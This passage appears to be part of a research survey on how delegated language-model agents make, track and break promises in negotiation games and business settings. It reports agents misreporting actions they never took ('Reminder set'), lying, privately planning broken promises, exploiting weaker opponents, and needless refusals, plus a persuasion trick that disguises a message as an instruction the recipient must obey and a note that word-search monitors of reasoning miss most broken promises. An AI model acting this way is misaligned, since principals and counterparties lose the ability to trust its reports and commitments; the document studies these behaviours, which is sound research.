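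Comparing promises in pairs can also miss a conflict. Suppose A can use 1,200 units this year and promises to buy 500 from each of three suppliers. It can keep any two of these promises but not all three. Günay and Yolum call a set of promises feasible if the debtor fulfils all of them in at least one possible future. An agent that finds its promises infeasible can delegate one, offer compensation for one, or choose which to break. Günay and Yolum suggest setting an order of preference in advance where possible. When an agent acts for a principal, the principal should set that order.

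### Who can release the agent

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep track of who can cancel a promise. An assistant shared by a team had promised one member to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Then the requester, a colleague, the requester's manager or a bot cancelled the request. Under the paper's rule, only the requester, someone the requester had named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the assistant from its promise.

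Six models each went through 1,080 test episodes and made opposite mistakes. Without a written policy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a promise in 83% of runs after an unrelated colleague directly cancelled it. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B carried out a promise in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled it. It usually acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the agenda was ready.

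With a one-paragraph policy, GPT-6.1 Sol almost stopped dropping promises on the word of someone who had no right to cancel them. The share of cases in which it did so without checking first fell from 28% to 1%. The policy did little to stop models from acting on promises that had been cancelled. Telling models only whom they owed made that error more common in three of the four models tested, while telling them whether the promise was still open reduced it. An agent's record therefore needs to show the current state of each promise as well as whom it is owed to.

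When the models kept their own ledger of promises, which they could also do, four out of five models stopped acting on cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna got 49% of cases fully right with the policy alone and 83% with the policy and the ledger.

These were colleagues in one company, who had little to gain by faking a cancellation. In a buying pool, B might gain by telling A's agent that C no longer expects A to order, so the agent should check with C, even if the message comes from someone important. Without a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the person concerned in 89% of runs when a colleague reported a cancellation, but never when the manager did.

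The same rule limits A's own managers. They can order the agent to break a promise to B, but only B can release A from it.

### When the pool breaks up or the principal changes its mind

Suppose B takes the supplier's private offer and leaves on 10 February. Entry 1 ends because its condition no longer holds, so A can talk to the supplier alone. Entries 2 and 3 refer to the joint contract that B has left, but neither A nor C has released the other. A and C need to decide whether to move these promises to a two-firm contract or drop them.

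Wang and colleagues designed software for such changes. Any amendment must deal with every outstanding obligation, including conditional ones not yet in force, and the old terms bind everyone until each firm whose consent is needed has confirmed the new ones. In their example, a road closure delays a delivery. While agreeing on a new date, the firms could easily forget the buyer's promise to pay when it accepts the goods. The software lists obligations from the record instead of from the proposed amendment, so the list includes the payment even if the firms forget it.

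On test cases chosen to challenge this mechanism, the outcome was correct 74% of the time with the check and 32% without it. An error rate of about one in four is still too high for an agent to amend important contracts unsupervised.

If the whole pool dissolves, conditional promises are the easiest to end. Günay and Yolum suggest that a party giving up a role can be released from them, but leave open what should happen to promises that are already due. If C has placed its order because A promised to do the same, A's promise should survive. Otherwise A could escape it by helping to break up the pool. Promises to keep B's costs secret should also survive, because B could not safely share them otherwise.

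The pool may also owe something to outsiders, such as rent for a shared warehouse. Singh treats a named group as a party that stays the same while its members come and go, so the pool still owes the rent after B leaves. When the last members leave, the landlord has nobody to collect from unless the lease names firms to take over the debt.

Suppose the pool stays together, but A's managers cancel the product that uses the part. In the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor that cancels a commitment before its condition comes true terminates it, while one that cancels afterwards violates it. By that rule, A could withdraw from entry 3 without a breach on 10 February, but not on 22 February, after C has ordered.

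Even an early withdrawal can hurt C, so A's agent should tell C immediately. With its principal's approval, the agent should also release C from entry 2, which A can do because A is the creditor. It should then ask C to release A from entry 3, and keep that entry open until C agrees. If C refuses, the managers have to choose between buying parts they don't need and breaking A's promise.

### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

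A chatbot that promises to remind someone tomorrow often cannot do so, because it will not run again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the operator has set up the agent, so it can be checked before the deadline.

The researchers gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as reminding the user to pay the rent or remembering an allergy for next time. Of the five set-ups they used, the first gave the model no tools and the second gave it basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each combined the basic tools with one more ability: scheduling tasks, saving memories, or passing work to human staff.

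A reply failed if it contained an empty promise or claimed an action that had not happened, such as "Reminder set". It also failed if the model promised to act and had the right tool but did not call it.

Given no tools and no statement of their limits, four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, mostly by making empty promises. GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4% of replies, mainly because it told users that it could not do what they asked.

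The 45.9% figure is probably too high, because the automatic checker sometimes counted an honest refusal as a promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate is at least 31.5% without these false alarms. They also wrote about half of the requests themselves, and these produced more failures than requests from existing collections. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies as well as the other models'. These problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

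Giving the small models a scheduler cut their failure rate to 14.8%, but they still failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 1.2%, with an uncertainty range from 0% to 4%. Tang and colleagues conclude that every model leaves some promises without the necessary tool call. That slightly overstates the scheduler results, because one of the small models, Gemma 4 12B, made every necessary call. But in the memory set-up, Qwen3.5 9B often promised to remember something without saving it.

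The researchers tried three fixes on the small models. The first added a few factual sentences about when the model runs and what it remembers. The second added instructions to call the right tool immediately or admit that it could not help. The third ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A needless refusal means the model declined a request it could have carried out.

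| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting worked best, but it requires an extra check of every reply and raised needless refusals by 5 points in the memory set-up. None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler more reliably. The rewriting step could not add a tool call, so a user who asked for a reminder got an honest answer but no reminder.

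An agent that speaks for an organisation may also make promises on behalf of other people in it. When the small models played a customer-service agent without tools, 27.3% of their promises were that a colleague or team would do something, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. A's agent might likewise tell the supplier that A's finance department will pay on Friday without checking with the department first.

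Tang and colleagues studied promises to users in a single exchange, so applying their results to rival parties is an inference. The same problem could easily arise between rivals, since a negotiating agent may also not know whether it will be running when a deadline arrives. An agent built on a frontier model would probably make few empty promises, but each could do a lot of harm. If A's agent promises C revised figures by Monday and never runs again, C cannot tell whether A broke the promise for gain.

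The agent's software could prevent much of this by holding back any message that contains a promise until the promise is in the ledger and a task for its deadline is in the scheduler.

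## How often language-model agents break their promises

An agent with a complete list of its promises may still break them. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models went back on what they had told other players at rates from 0% to almost 99%. The rate depended partly on the model, but at least as much on the game and the definition of a promise.

### Promises in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* measured promise-keeping in full-press Diplomacy. Each turn, the players exchanged messages over three rounds. Each agent then labelled every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally, and wrote a private diary entry that summarised the talks and listed the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them. Agents were told that they would not see the full negotiations again when they chose their orders, so they could easily lose track of a promise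 they had left out of the diary.

The researchers tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages, and another compared them with the orders France gave that turn. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

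| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Kimi K2 promised joint attacks far more often than the other models, but that explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The two models broke promises to attack or support about equally often, but Kimi K2 broke promises of non-aggression and neutrality between two and three times as often as Gemini.

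Broken promises of neutrality are the best evidence of disloyalty in the table. A player can usually keep such a promise by leaving the other player alone, so breaking it takes a deliberate move. A broken promise of support is weaker evidence because it may be a mistake, since keeping the promise requires writing exactly the right order at the right time.

The researchers think the models make promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. That may be true, but their counting method probably inflated the figures for attack and support promises. They counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark. An agent that tried to support its ally but got the order wrong could be counted as breaking its promise. The list of possible moves given to agents also left out support for other powers'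 units, so agents had to work out those orders themselves. A 14% error rate cannot explain a 76% rate of broken promises, but orders to support an ally were probably wrong more often than the average order.

The definition of a promise was also very broad. GPT-4o had instructions to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises. If France writes "Let's attack Germany" and England refuses, France has no reason to go ahead alone, yet the dropped plan may count as a broken promise. A ledger of commitments would record it only as a proposal that nobody accepted. Conditional promises raise a similar problem. The second judge had instructions to look at what the sender did, so it might miss that the other player had failed to meet the condition.

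It is also unclear whether the judges were accurate. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages three times with different settings, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5. Chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, so the runs were halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All three runs used the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes.

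The setting also encouraged betrayal. The agents had instructions to expand aggressively and treat control of 18 supply centres as the only goal. Asking them in the diary whether they intended to keep their agreements presented betrayal as a normal option.

People playing the same game seem to break their promises somewhat less often. In the human games that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed, players failed to carry out 24% of their apparent agreements, although the true rate is probably higher.

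### Friends, enemies and persuasion

Kimi K2 treated weak and strong opponents very differently in two of the games. As France, it threatened Italy, played by a small model, with war unless Italy pulled its armies back. Italy did, but France invaded less than two game years later. As Turkey, facing Russia played by OpenAI's o3, Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia took it and kept attacking. When Turkey was about to be eliminated, it agreed to disband its last fleet and told Russia about Italy's plans. Two games are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that a model's record against one opponent may be a poor guide to how it will treat another.

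Two agents often disagree about whether they are allies, judging by the labels they give each other. Even for the models with the best-matched labels, including Kimi K2, the two sides chose the same label only 60% to 70% of the time. In more than 40% of its relationships, GPT-4o gave the other power a worse label than it received, for example treating a power as an enemy when that power considered itself neutral. Llama 4 Maverick gave the other power a better label than it received 40% of the time. As agents grew stronger, they tended to label everyone else an enemy, while the labels they received stayed closer to neutral.

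Kimi K2 combined well-matched labels with the highest rate of broken promises, which supports keeping a party's allegiance separate from its reliability.

The researchers also tested whether an isolated player could improve its relationships through negotiation. Every other power started out considering Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to change this using a set method, such as reason, apology or lying. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method and counted a success with each power that moved its label for Turkey at least one step away from "enemy".

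Apologies and lies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. In another condition, Turkey disguised part of its message as an instruction that the recipient had to obey. This worked about as often as the best ordinary method but shifted the labels more than twice as far. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models.

All the listeners were copies of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger models. The results also cover only what the listeners wrote down, because the test stopped before anyone gave orders. A power that relabelled Turkey "unfriendly" might still have attacked it. A delegated agent should change its view of a rival only when the rival has done something, since a rival can apologize without changing its behavior.

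### Announcements that somebody else wrote

Simpler games remove the problem of orders that go wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six of them:

- In Diner's Dilemma, each person orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and everyone splits the bill equally.
- In El Farol Bar, each person goes to a bar or stays at home, and the bar is fun only if fewer than half of them go.
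- In Volunteer's Dilemma, somebody has to give up a small reward or everyone suffers a large loss.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, each person catches up to five fish from a lake that collapses if the total is too high.
- In Public Goods, each person puts up to five tokens in a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In Weakest Link, each person chooses how much costly effort to make, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward.

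Each model played single rounds of each game in groups of three to five. The prompt contained the model's own public announcement and those of the other players, and the model then made its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers assigned these announcements to the models, going through every option in turn so that all models would face the same situations. The 56.6% therefore does not measure how often models break promises they chose to make.

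Many of the assigned announcements were also bad moves. In one example, the lake collapses if three people catch more than nine fish in total. The model has supposedly announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone does as announced, they catch ten, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and everyone gains, but the study counts this as breaking a promise.

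A model that ignored its own announcements would act against them 67% of the time, averaged over the six games. Its choice would differ from the announcement half of the time in the three games with two options, because the researchers assigned both options equally often, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini scored 66.7% at every group size, exactly as if it had ignored its announcements. The average model scored 56.6%, so assigned announcements seem to have had some influence on what models did, though not much.

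Models departed from what they had announced 73% of the time on average when they could gain without hurting the group, but 38% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. They therefore seem to have been more reluctant to break their word when it would hurt the others, at least in games where they could see the full consequences.

Individual models' honesty varied from game to game. In Public Goods, where every profitable departure hurts the group, GPT-5 departed from 83% of its announcements in groups of three, while Qwen3-30B departed from none. In El Farol Bar, GPT-5 departed from 50% of its announcements and Qwen3-30B departed from all of its announcements.

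### Do the models notice?

Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking a promise. They had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind each of 20,428 departures from an announcement, on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (reasoning about the announcement as a strategic tool). They conclude that most promise-breaking happens without the model mentioning it in its reasoning.

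That conclusion is true of the total, but not of most models. In 54% of all cases, the reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. The share was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, two small models that together produced more than a quarter of the cases. Without these two models, the share falls to 42%. It was 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B. But the reasoning openly discussed lying, breaking promises or strategy in only 16% of all cases.

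When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a broken promise, that is also weak evidence that the model was unaware of it. The models were told to give only "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning their models show. If a model is told that it announced something it never chose, it may also not treat the announcement as a promise.

In one published example, Qwen3-30B reasoned that it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was to catch five. The researchers asked each question five times and recorded the most common answer, so the reasoning may have come from a run that gave a different answer. Qwen3-30B gave the same answer all five times in only 22% of cases, so some of its apparent lies may just be inconsistent answers.

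If a delegated agent's reasoning doesn't mention a promise it has made, that is still a warning sign that it may break the promise. A monitor that searches the reasoning for words such as "deceive" would miss most promises broken this way. Comparing the agent's actions with a list of its commitments would catch them, whether or not the agent had noticed it was breaking a promise.

### Announcements the agents made themselves

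*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, let the agents choose their own words. It used the same six games, with groups of five agents playing ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan with its intended action and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements one after another, and each chose its real action in secret. After the round, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

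When all five agents ran on the same model, they departed from their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

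Llama 4 Maverick departed from its announcements more often than any other model in El Farol Bar, but by far the least often in Tragedy of the Commons. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from an announcement in Weakest Link, where it always made the maximum effort and had nothing to gain by lying, but it did most of the time in Volunteer's Dilemma.

Across all 18 combinations of model and game, the agents had privately planned about 79% of their broken promises before making the announcement. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, where under 5% were planned in advance. There, the agents mostly planned to do what they announced, then changed their plans after hearing from the others.

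The two experiments tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that models rarely notice their broken promises. In the first, the model had never planned the announcement. In the second, the researchers asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, and told it that its final choice would be private. Separate questions practically suggest that the two answers could differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

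### Honest rivals

In several games, the agents kept their word more often in later rounds. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 departed from 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 100% to 8%.

By the last round, both the GPT and the Claude agents mostly did what they said, but their earnings show that the Claude agents cooperated more. An agent that contributes nothing and receives nothing keeps its 5 tokens, and if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 7.5. The GPT agents averaged 5.03 because they had stopped pretending to cooperate and now truthfully announced that they would contribute almost nothing. The Claude agents averaged 6.07, which means that they contributed about two tokens each.

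The two groups would score about the same on promises kept, although only one of them contained useful partners. The GPT agents were honest but acted as rivals.

The agents' trust ratings also did not track cooperation. When Claude and GPT agents played Diner's Dilemma together, at first they promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose. Every agent earned 2.00 throughout, though each could have earned 3.00 if they had all ordered the cheap dish.

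### When false announcements left everyone better off

In Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, and the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Each of the five diners gains 5 − 2 = 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 10 − 8 = 2 if they all order the expensive one.

A diner still does better by ordering the expensive dish. It is worth 5 more to them and adds 6 to the bill, but they pay only a fifth of that, 1.2. They gain 3.8, while each of the other four loses 1.2.

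GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their promises at similar rates in this game, 97% and 98%. The GPT agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00. In nearly every round, the Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 on average, almost the most that a whole group can earn.

The Llama agents' false announcements were therefore not betrayals. They harmed no one, and apparently no one relied on them, since the agents rated each other's trustworthiness at 1.07 out of 5. That rating accurately reflected how unreliable their announcements were, but it was a poor guide to how well they treated each other.

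An announcement that is nearly always false can be as useful as one that is nearly always true. The Llama agents had only two options, so anyone who knew their record could predict their orders by assuming the opposite of what they said. An unreliable partner is harder to deal with when its announcements are true about half the time, as GPT-5.2's were in El Farol Bar.

Llama's 98.6% in El Farol Bar had a worse outcome. The agents announced they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so almost all of them earned nothing. Two of the five could have gone each time and earned 10 apiece. Hearing that everyone planned to go may have kept them away.

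### When different models meet

Business agents will often deal with agents built on other companies' models. Shi and colleagues studied this by putting one or two agents built on one model in a group with agents built on another. In Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

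The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats an announcement as binding and adjusts its behaviour to it, whereas GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. If Llama hears four promises to order the cheap dish, it orders the cheap dish too and ends up paying for the expensive meals the others order instead. Letting Llama speak last, after hearing everyone else, widened the gaps. There was no gap between GPT and Claude, which both ordered the expensive dish.

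The earnings show that Llama ordered the cheap dish too often for its own good. When only one agent orders it, that agent earns −1.8 and the other four earn 3.2 each. The average earnings are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

The results do not show that Llama did this because it believed the other agents' announcements. It lost more with the Claude agents, whose announcements were false only 14% of the time, than with the GPT agents, whose announcements were false 79% of the time. The Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, so they must usually have announced it in advance, yet Llama often ordered the cheap dish anyway. When Llama played with copies of itself, it also ignored its own announcements almost completely, which would be unexpected if it considered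 them binding.

A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others say. Testing the researchers' explanation would require changing only what the others announce and seeing whether Llama's orders change too.

The gaps also depended on the mix of agents. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents did, whereas a single Llama agent earned less than the GPT agents in its group. A gap does not always mean that one side is exploiting the other. In El Farol Bar, a single Claude agent averaged 7.40 while the four Llama agents in its group earned almost nothing, because it went to a bar that they had left empty.

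Whatever the cause, the gaps matter to a principal because an agent that has done well in tests against copies of itself may lose badly to a different model. Two firms' agents could agree on which messages count as commitments before relying on each other's announcements.

An informal experiment from January 2026 also found that one model behaved differently depending on its opponents. Four models played 162 games of So Long Sucker, which the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950 so that winning requires betraying an ally. In the longer games, Gemini 3 Flash won 90% of the time, often by offering to look after other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then keeping them. When it played against copies of itself, the copies took turns instead of using the bank. The comparison was weak because the other three models were all open-weight, and at least one of them seems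 to have had trouble remembering who held which chips. Gemini's 90% win rate may therefore be due more to weak opponents than to its skill at deception.

### How often states honour their alliances

People also break serious promises, including alliance treaties in wartime. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states did what their alliance treaties required about 75% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, put the figure at about 50% for 1816 to 2003.

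The longer period explains most of the difference. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured about 66% of their commitments before 1945, but only about 22% afterwards. They also used newer data, which lowered the estimate for the earlier period.

How researchers define a commitment matters even more. An influential earlier estimate put the reliability of alliances at only 27% because it was based on whether allies fought on the same side. Many treaties require less, such as staying neutral or helping against one particular enemy. When Leeds and colleagues checked each treaty's terms, they found that most of the apparent betrayals were not violations. GPT-4o's broad definition of a promise in the Diplomacy study may have caused a similar error.

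Wars are also an unrepresentative test, because a government considering an attack has reason to choose a victim whose allies look likely to stay out. The strongest alliances may prevent wars altogether and so never appear in the count. States may therefore be more reliable allies in general than these figures suggest.

The models in the Diplomacy study carried out 49% to 65% of their agreements, a share called the follow-through rate. The similarity to the rate for states means little, because the models were making small promises about the current turn of a game, and keeping them could lose a model at most a few provinces. The rate for states is based on treaties that could send their armies to war.

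### Why one honesty rate cannot describe a model

The average rate of broken promises depends on which games are included. Across the six games in which the models made their own announcements, GPT-5.2 departed from 48% of its announcements and Claude Opus 4.6 from 33%. Without Diner's Dilemma, the rates are 39% and 34%, and most of the gap between the models disappears. No mix of games is the correct one, because each firm's agent will face different temptations to break its promises.

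Instructions can also change a model's conduct. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the share of Mistral Small's orders that told a unit to stay put fell from 59% to 24% under more aggressive prompts. The paper did not test how such prompts affect promises, but other instructions might well make a model break its word more or less often. The experiments with simple games told the agents only to maximise their own payoff, so they show little about an agent instructed to keep its promises.

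Counting broken promises also misses deception that involves no promise. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could talk freely. When they planned to deceive each other, they did it by staying silent, which a check of their messages could not detect. In the buying pool, an agent could keep every promise it made to C and still hide the supplier's offer.

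To find out whether to trust its own agent, a firm has to test it with the mandate it will have in use, on the kinds of promises it will make, against partners that run on other models. The test should separate unkept promises into those the agent could not carry out, those whose conditions failed, and those it chose to break while somebody was relying on them. The agent may need better tools in the first case and a better ledger in the second. In the third, the firm has to change what the agent gains or loses by breaking its word.

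## Choosing partners and deciding when to leave them

Suppose firm A saves 30 in the three-firm buying pool, and the supplier then raises its discount so that any two firms buying together save 72. Firm B offers A 40 of the 72 to leave with it and shut out C. A gains 10 if B keeps its word, but saves nothing if B then deserts it for C.

If B deserts with probability p, A can expect 40 × (1 − p) from leaving, which is more than 30 only if p is below 25%. This calculation leaves out any harm to A's reputation and any penalty for breaking its promise to C.

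B has a strong reason to leave, since it keeps only 32 in the new pair and C could offer it 40, as in the earlier cycle of offers. The more B gives A, the more easily C can lure B away.

How A's agent estimates p can reverse the decision. The earlier estimate, based on counting B's ten kept promises, gave a 92% chance that B would keep the next one, which makes leaving worth about 37. The estimate that allowed for the possibility that B was calculating gave about 53%, which makes leaving worth only 21.

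### What the answer depends on

Besides p, the agent has to estimate what A would get by staying (s), by leaving with a loyal B (g) and by leaving with a B that deserts (d), as well as what the breach of promise would cost A (k). Leaving pays if

p < (g − k − s) / (g − d).

The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change to the example | Leaving pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| B offers 36 instead of 40 | 17% |
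| Breaking the promise to C costs A 5 | 12.5% |
| Breaking the promise to C costs A 10 | Leaving never pays |
| If A stays, there is a 20% chance that B and C leave without it | 40% |
| If B deserts, A has an even chance of pairing with C for 36 | 45% |

B's offer is a sign that staying in the pool is risky too, because B can make the same offer to C if A refuses. If B is as likely to abandon A in the pool as in the pair, leaving is the better choice however high that chance is, setting aside what A loses by the breach.

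That cost can cancel the gain from breaking a promise even if it is not large. If breaking its promise gives A a one-in-three chance of missing next year's pool, also worth 30, A loses 10 on average, which is as much as it gained. The principal should set the penalty for a broken promise and also say how much risk it accepts, because a firm that could not survive a year at full price may prefer a safe 30 to a gamble worth 35 on average.

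### Whom to approach first

An agent building an alliance faces a similar problem, because the value of each step depends on what the others do next. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with frontline negotiators, who usually build agreements through a series of deals between two or a few parties. In the benchmark's games, players choose whom to approach, add commitments that nobody can withdraw, and receive their rewards only at the end.

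The researchers compared three ways of valuing a half-finished agreement and found that none was best in every kind of game. The first counts only what the commitments made so far would yield. An agent using the second assumes that the good outcomes will happen anyway, so it looks mainly at the harm a new commitment could do. An agent using the third assumes that other players may bring about bad outcomes whenever they have reason to, so it accepts early losses to secure progress.

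Suppose the supplier gives a discount only after three firms each commit to 500 units. An agent that counts only present gains would never commit first, because doing so would cost A money without getting the discount, but an agent that expects the others to follow might commit too easily. The players in these games knew each other's preferences exactly, so real negotiators face a harder problem.

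Language models may also choose partners for poor reasons. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), candidates had equal capability but different personality descriptions, and the descriptions still affected which partners the agents chose. Agents with no assigned personality mostly chose conscientious partners, while agents with a conscientious personality preferred vigilant or open ones. A rival's agent can give any description of itself, so a delegated agent should choose partners by their past conduct and present incentives.

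### A conquest game with people and agents

O'Neill and colleagues designed their conquest game so that players would need each other for a while and then come into conflict. The map has 12 territories. Ten form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. To win, a player must hold two diagonally opposite regions, and only that player knows which two. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

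On each turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two extra troops on other players' territories (called "support"). Players cannot use these troops on their own territories, so they lose nothing directly by giving them away, but doing so strengthens a rival.

The researchers recruited 40 students and faculty members to play 82 games, with one person facing three agents in each. They then ran the same 82 starting positions with agents in all four seats. The agents used six models of varying strength. The researchers also tested one of the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately.

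| Measure | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements carried out | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
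| Negotiations with deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Separation of negotiation and attack targets | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The paper's introduction and detailed results give 73.5% as the rate at which people closed deals, which is probably correct, but its discussion of results gives 83.5%. By either figure, people walked away from negotiations more often than the agents did.

People also drove harder bargains. They received more than five promises of support for each one they gave, while the average agent gave more than it received. This may have helped people win, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they did while giving almost two promises of support for each one it received and accepting most offers unchanged. The average agent's low win rate is partly due to the three weaker models included in the average.

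O'Neill and colleagues found that people were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which carried out 12 percentage points more of its agreements. They also describe people as significantly less reliable than the agents in general, but the gap between people and the average agent is only about 5 points, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 43% of the time if the two were equally reliable.

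Gemini 3.1 Pro also deceived others in more of its negotiations than the average agent, although it kept more of its agreements. GPT-5.2 judged whether agents had been deceptive, based partly on their private notes. It counted both lying and hiding important intentions in bad faith as deception.

The last row of the table measures how much a player's negotiating partners differed from the opponents it attacked. A player scores 1 if it never attacks anyone it negotiates with, and 0.8 if it has two conversations with a single opponent and attacks it ten times. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more willing than the average agent to fight opponents they also negotiated with. The measure ignores the order of events, so it doesn't distinguish a player who makes peace after a war from one who attacks a former partner.

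### Instructions that won more games

O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's behavior in each game, using 162 starting positions. In one test they banned it from negotiating, and in the others they added a sentence or two to its instructions. The win counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Change | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
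| None | 36 (22.2%) | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 20 (12.3%) | – | – |
| Keep to one partner | 27 (16.7%) | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Bargain harder | 50 (30.9%) | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Seek support | 50 (30.9%) | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 53 (32.7%) | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The ban shows the disadvantage of being the only player who cannot negotiate, since the other three could still make deals with each other. The evidence against keeping to one partner is weaker, because a drop of nine wins could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Agents instructed to keep to one partner also deceived less and kept more of their agreements. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that dealing repeatedly with the same partner makes agents more reliable. But the instruction itself may be the cause, since it required the agent to return to its partner every turn "regardless of circumstances".

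The three instructions that raised the win rate each had a statistically significant effect by the usual test when compared with no change. But the researchers compared five changes with the same baseline, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of the five differences in win rate meets that threshold. The results are promising but need to be replicated.

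The agents that bargained harder still closed 95% of their negotiations, so their opponents seem to have conceded rather than walked away. People walk away more often, so the same demands might fail against them. The advantage would also disappear if every agent had the same instruction, because each game has only one winner.

### Would deception still pay if the parties met again?

Agents that used deception as a strategy won only three more games in 162 than agents that sought support, a difference too small to mean much. Seeking support is a better comparison for an honest strategy than bargaining harder, because telling agents to bargain harder also made them more deceptive and less reliable. Agents that sought support were about as honest as before, but they still deceived someone in more than a fifth of their negotiations.

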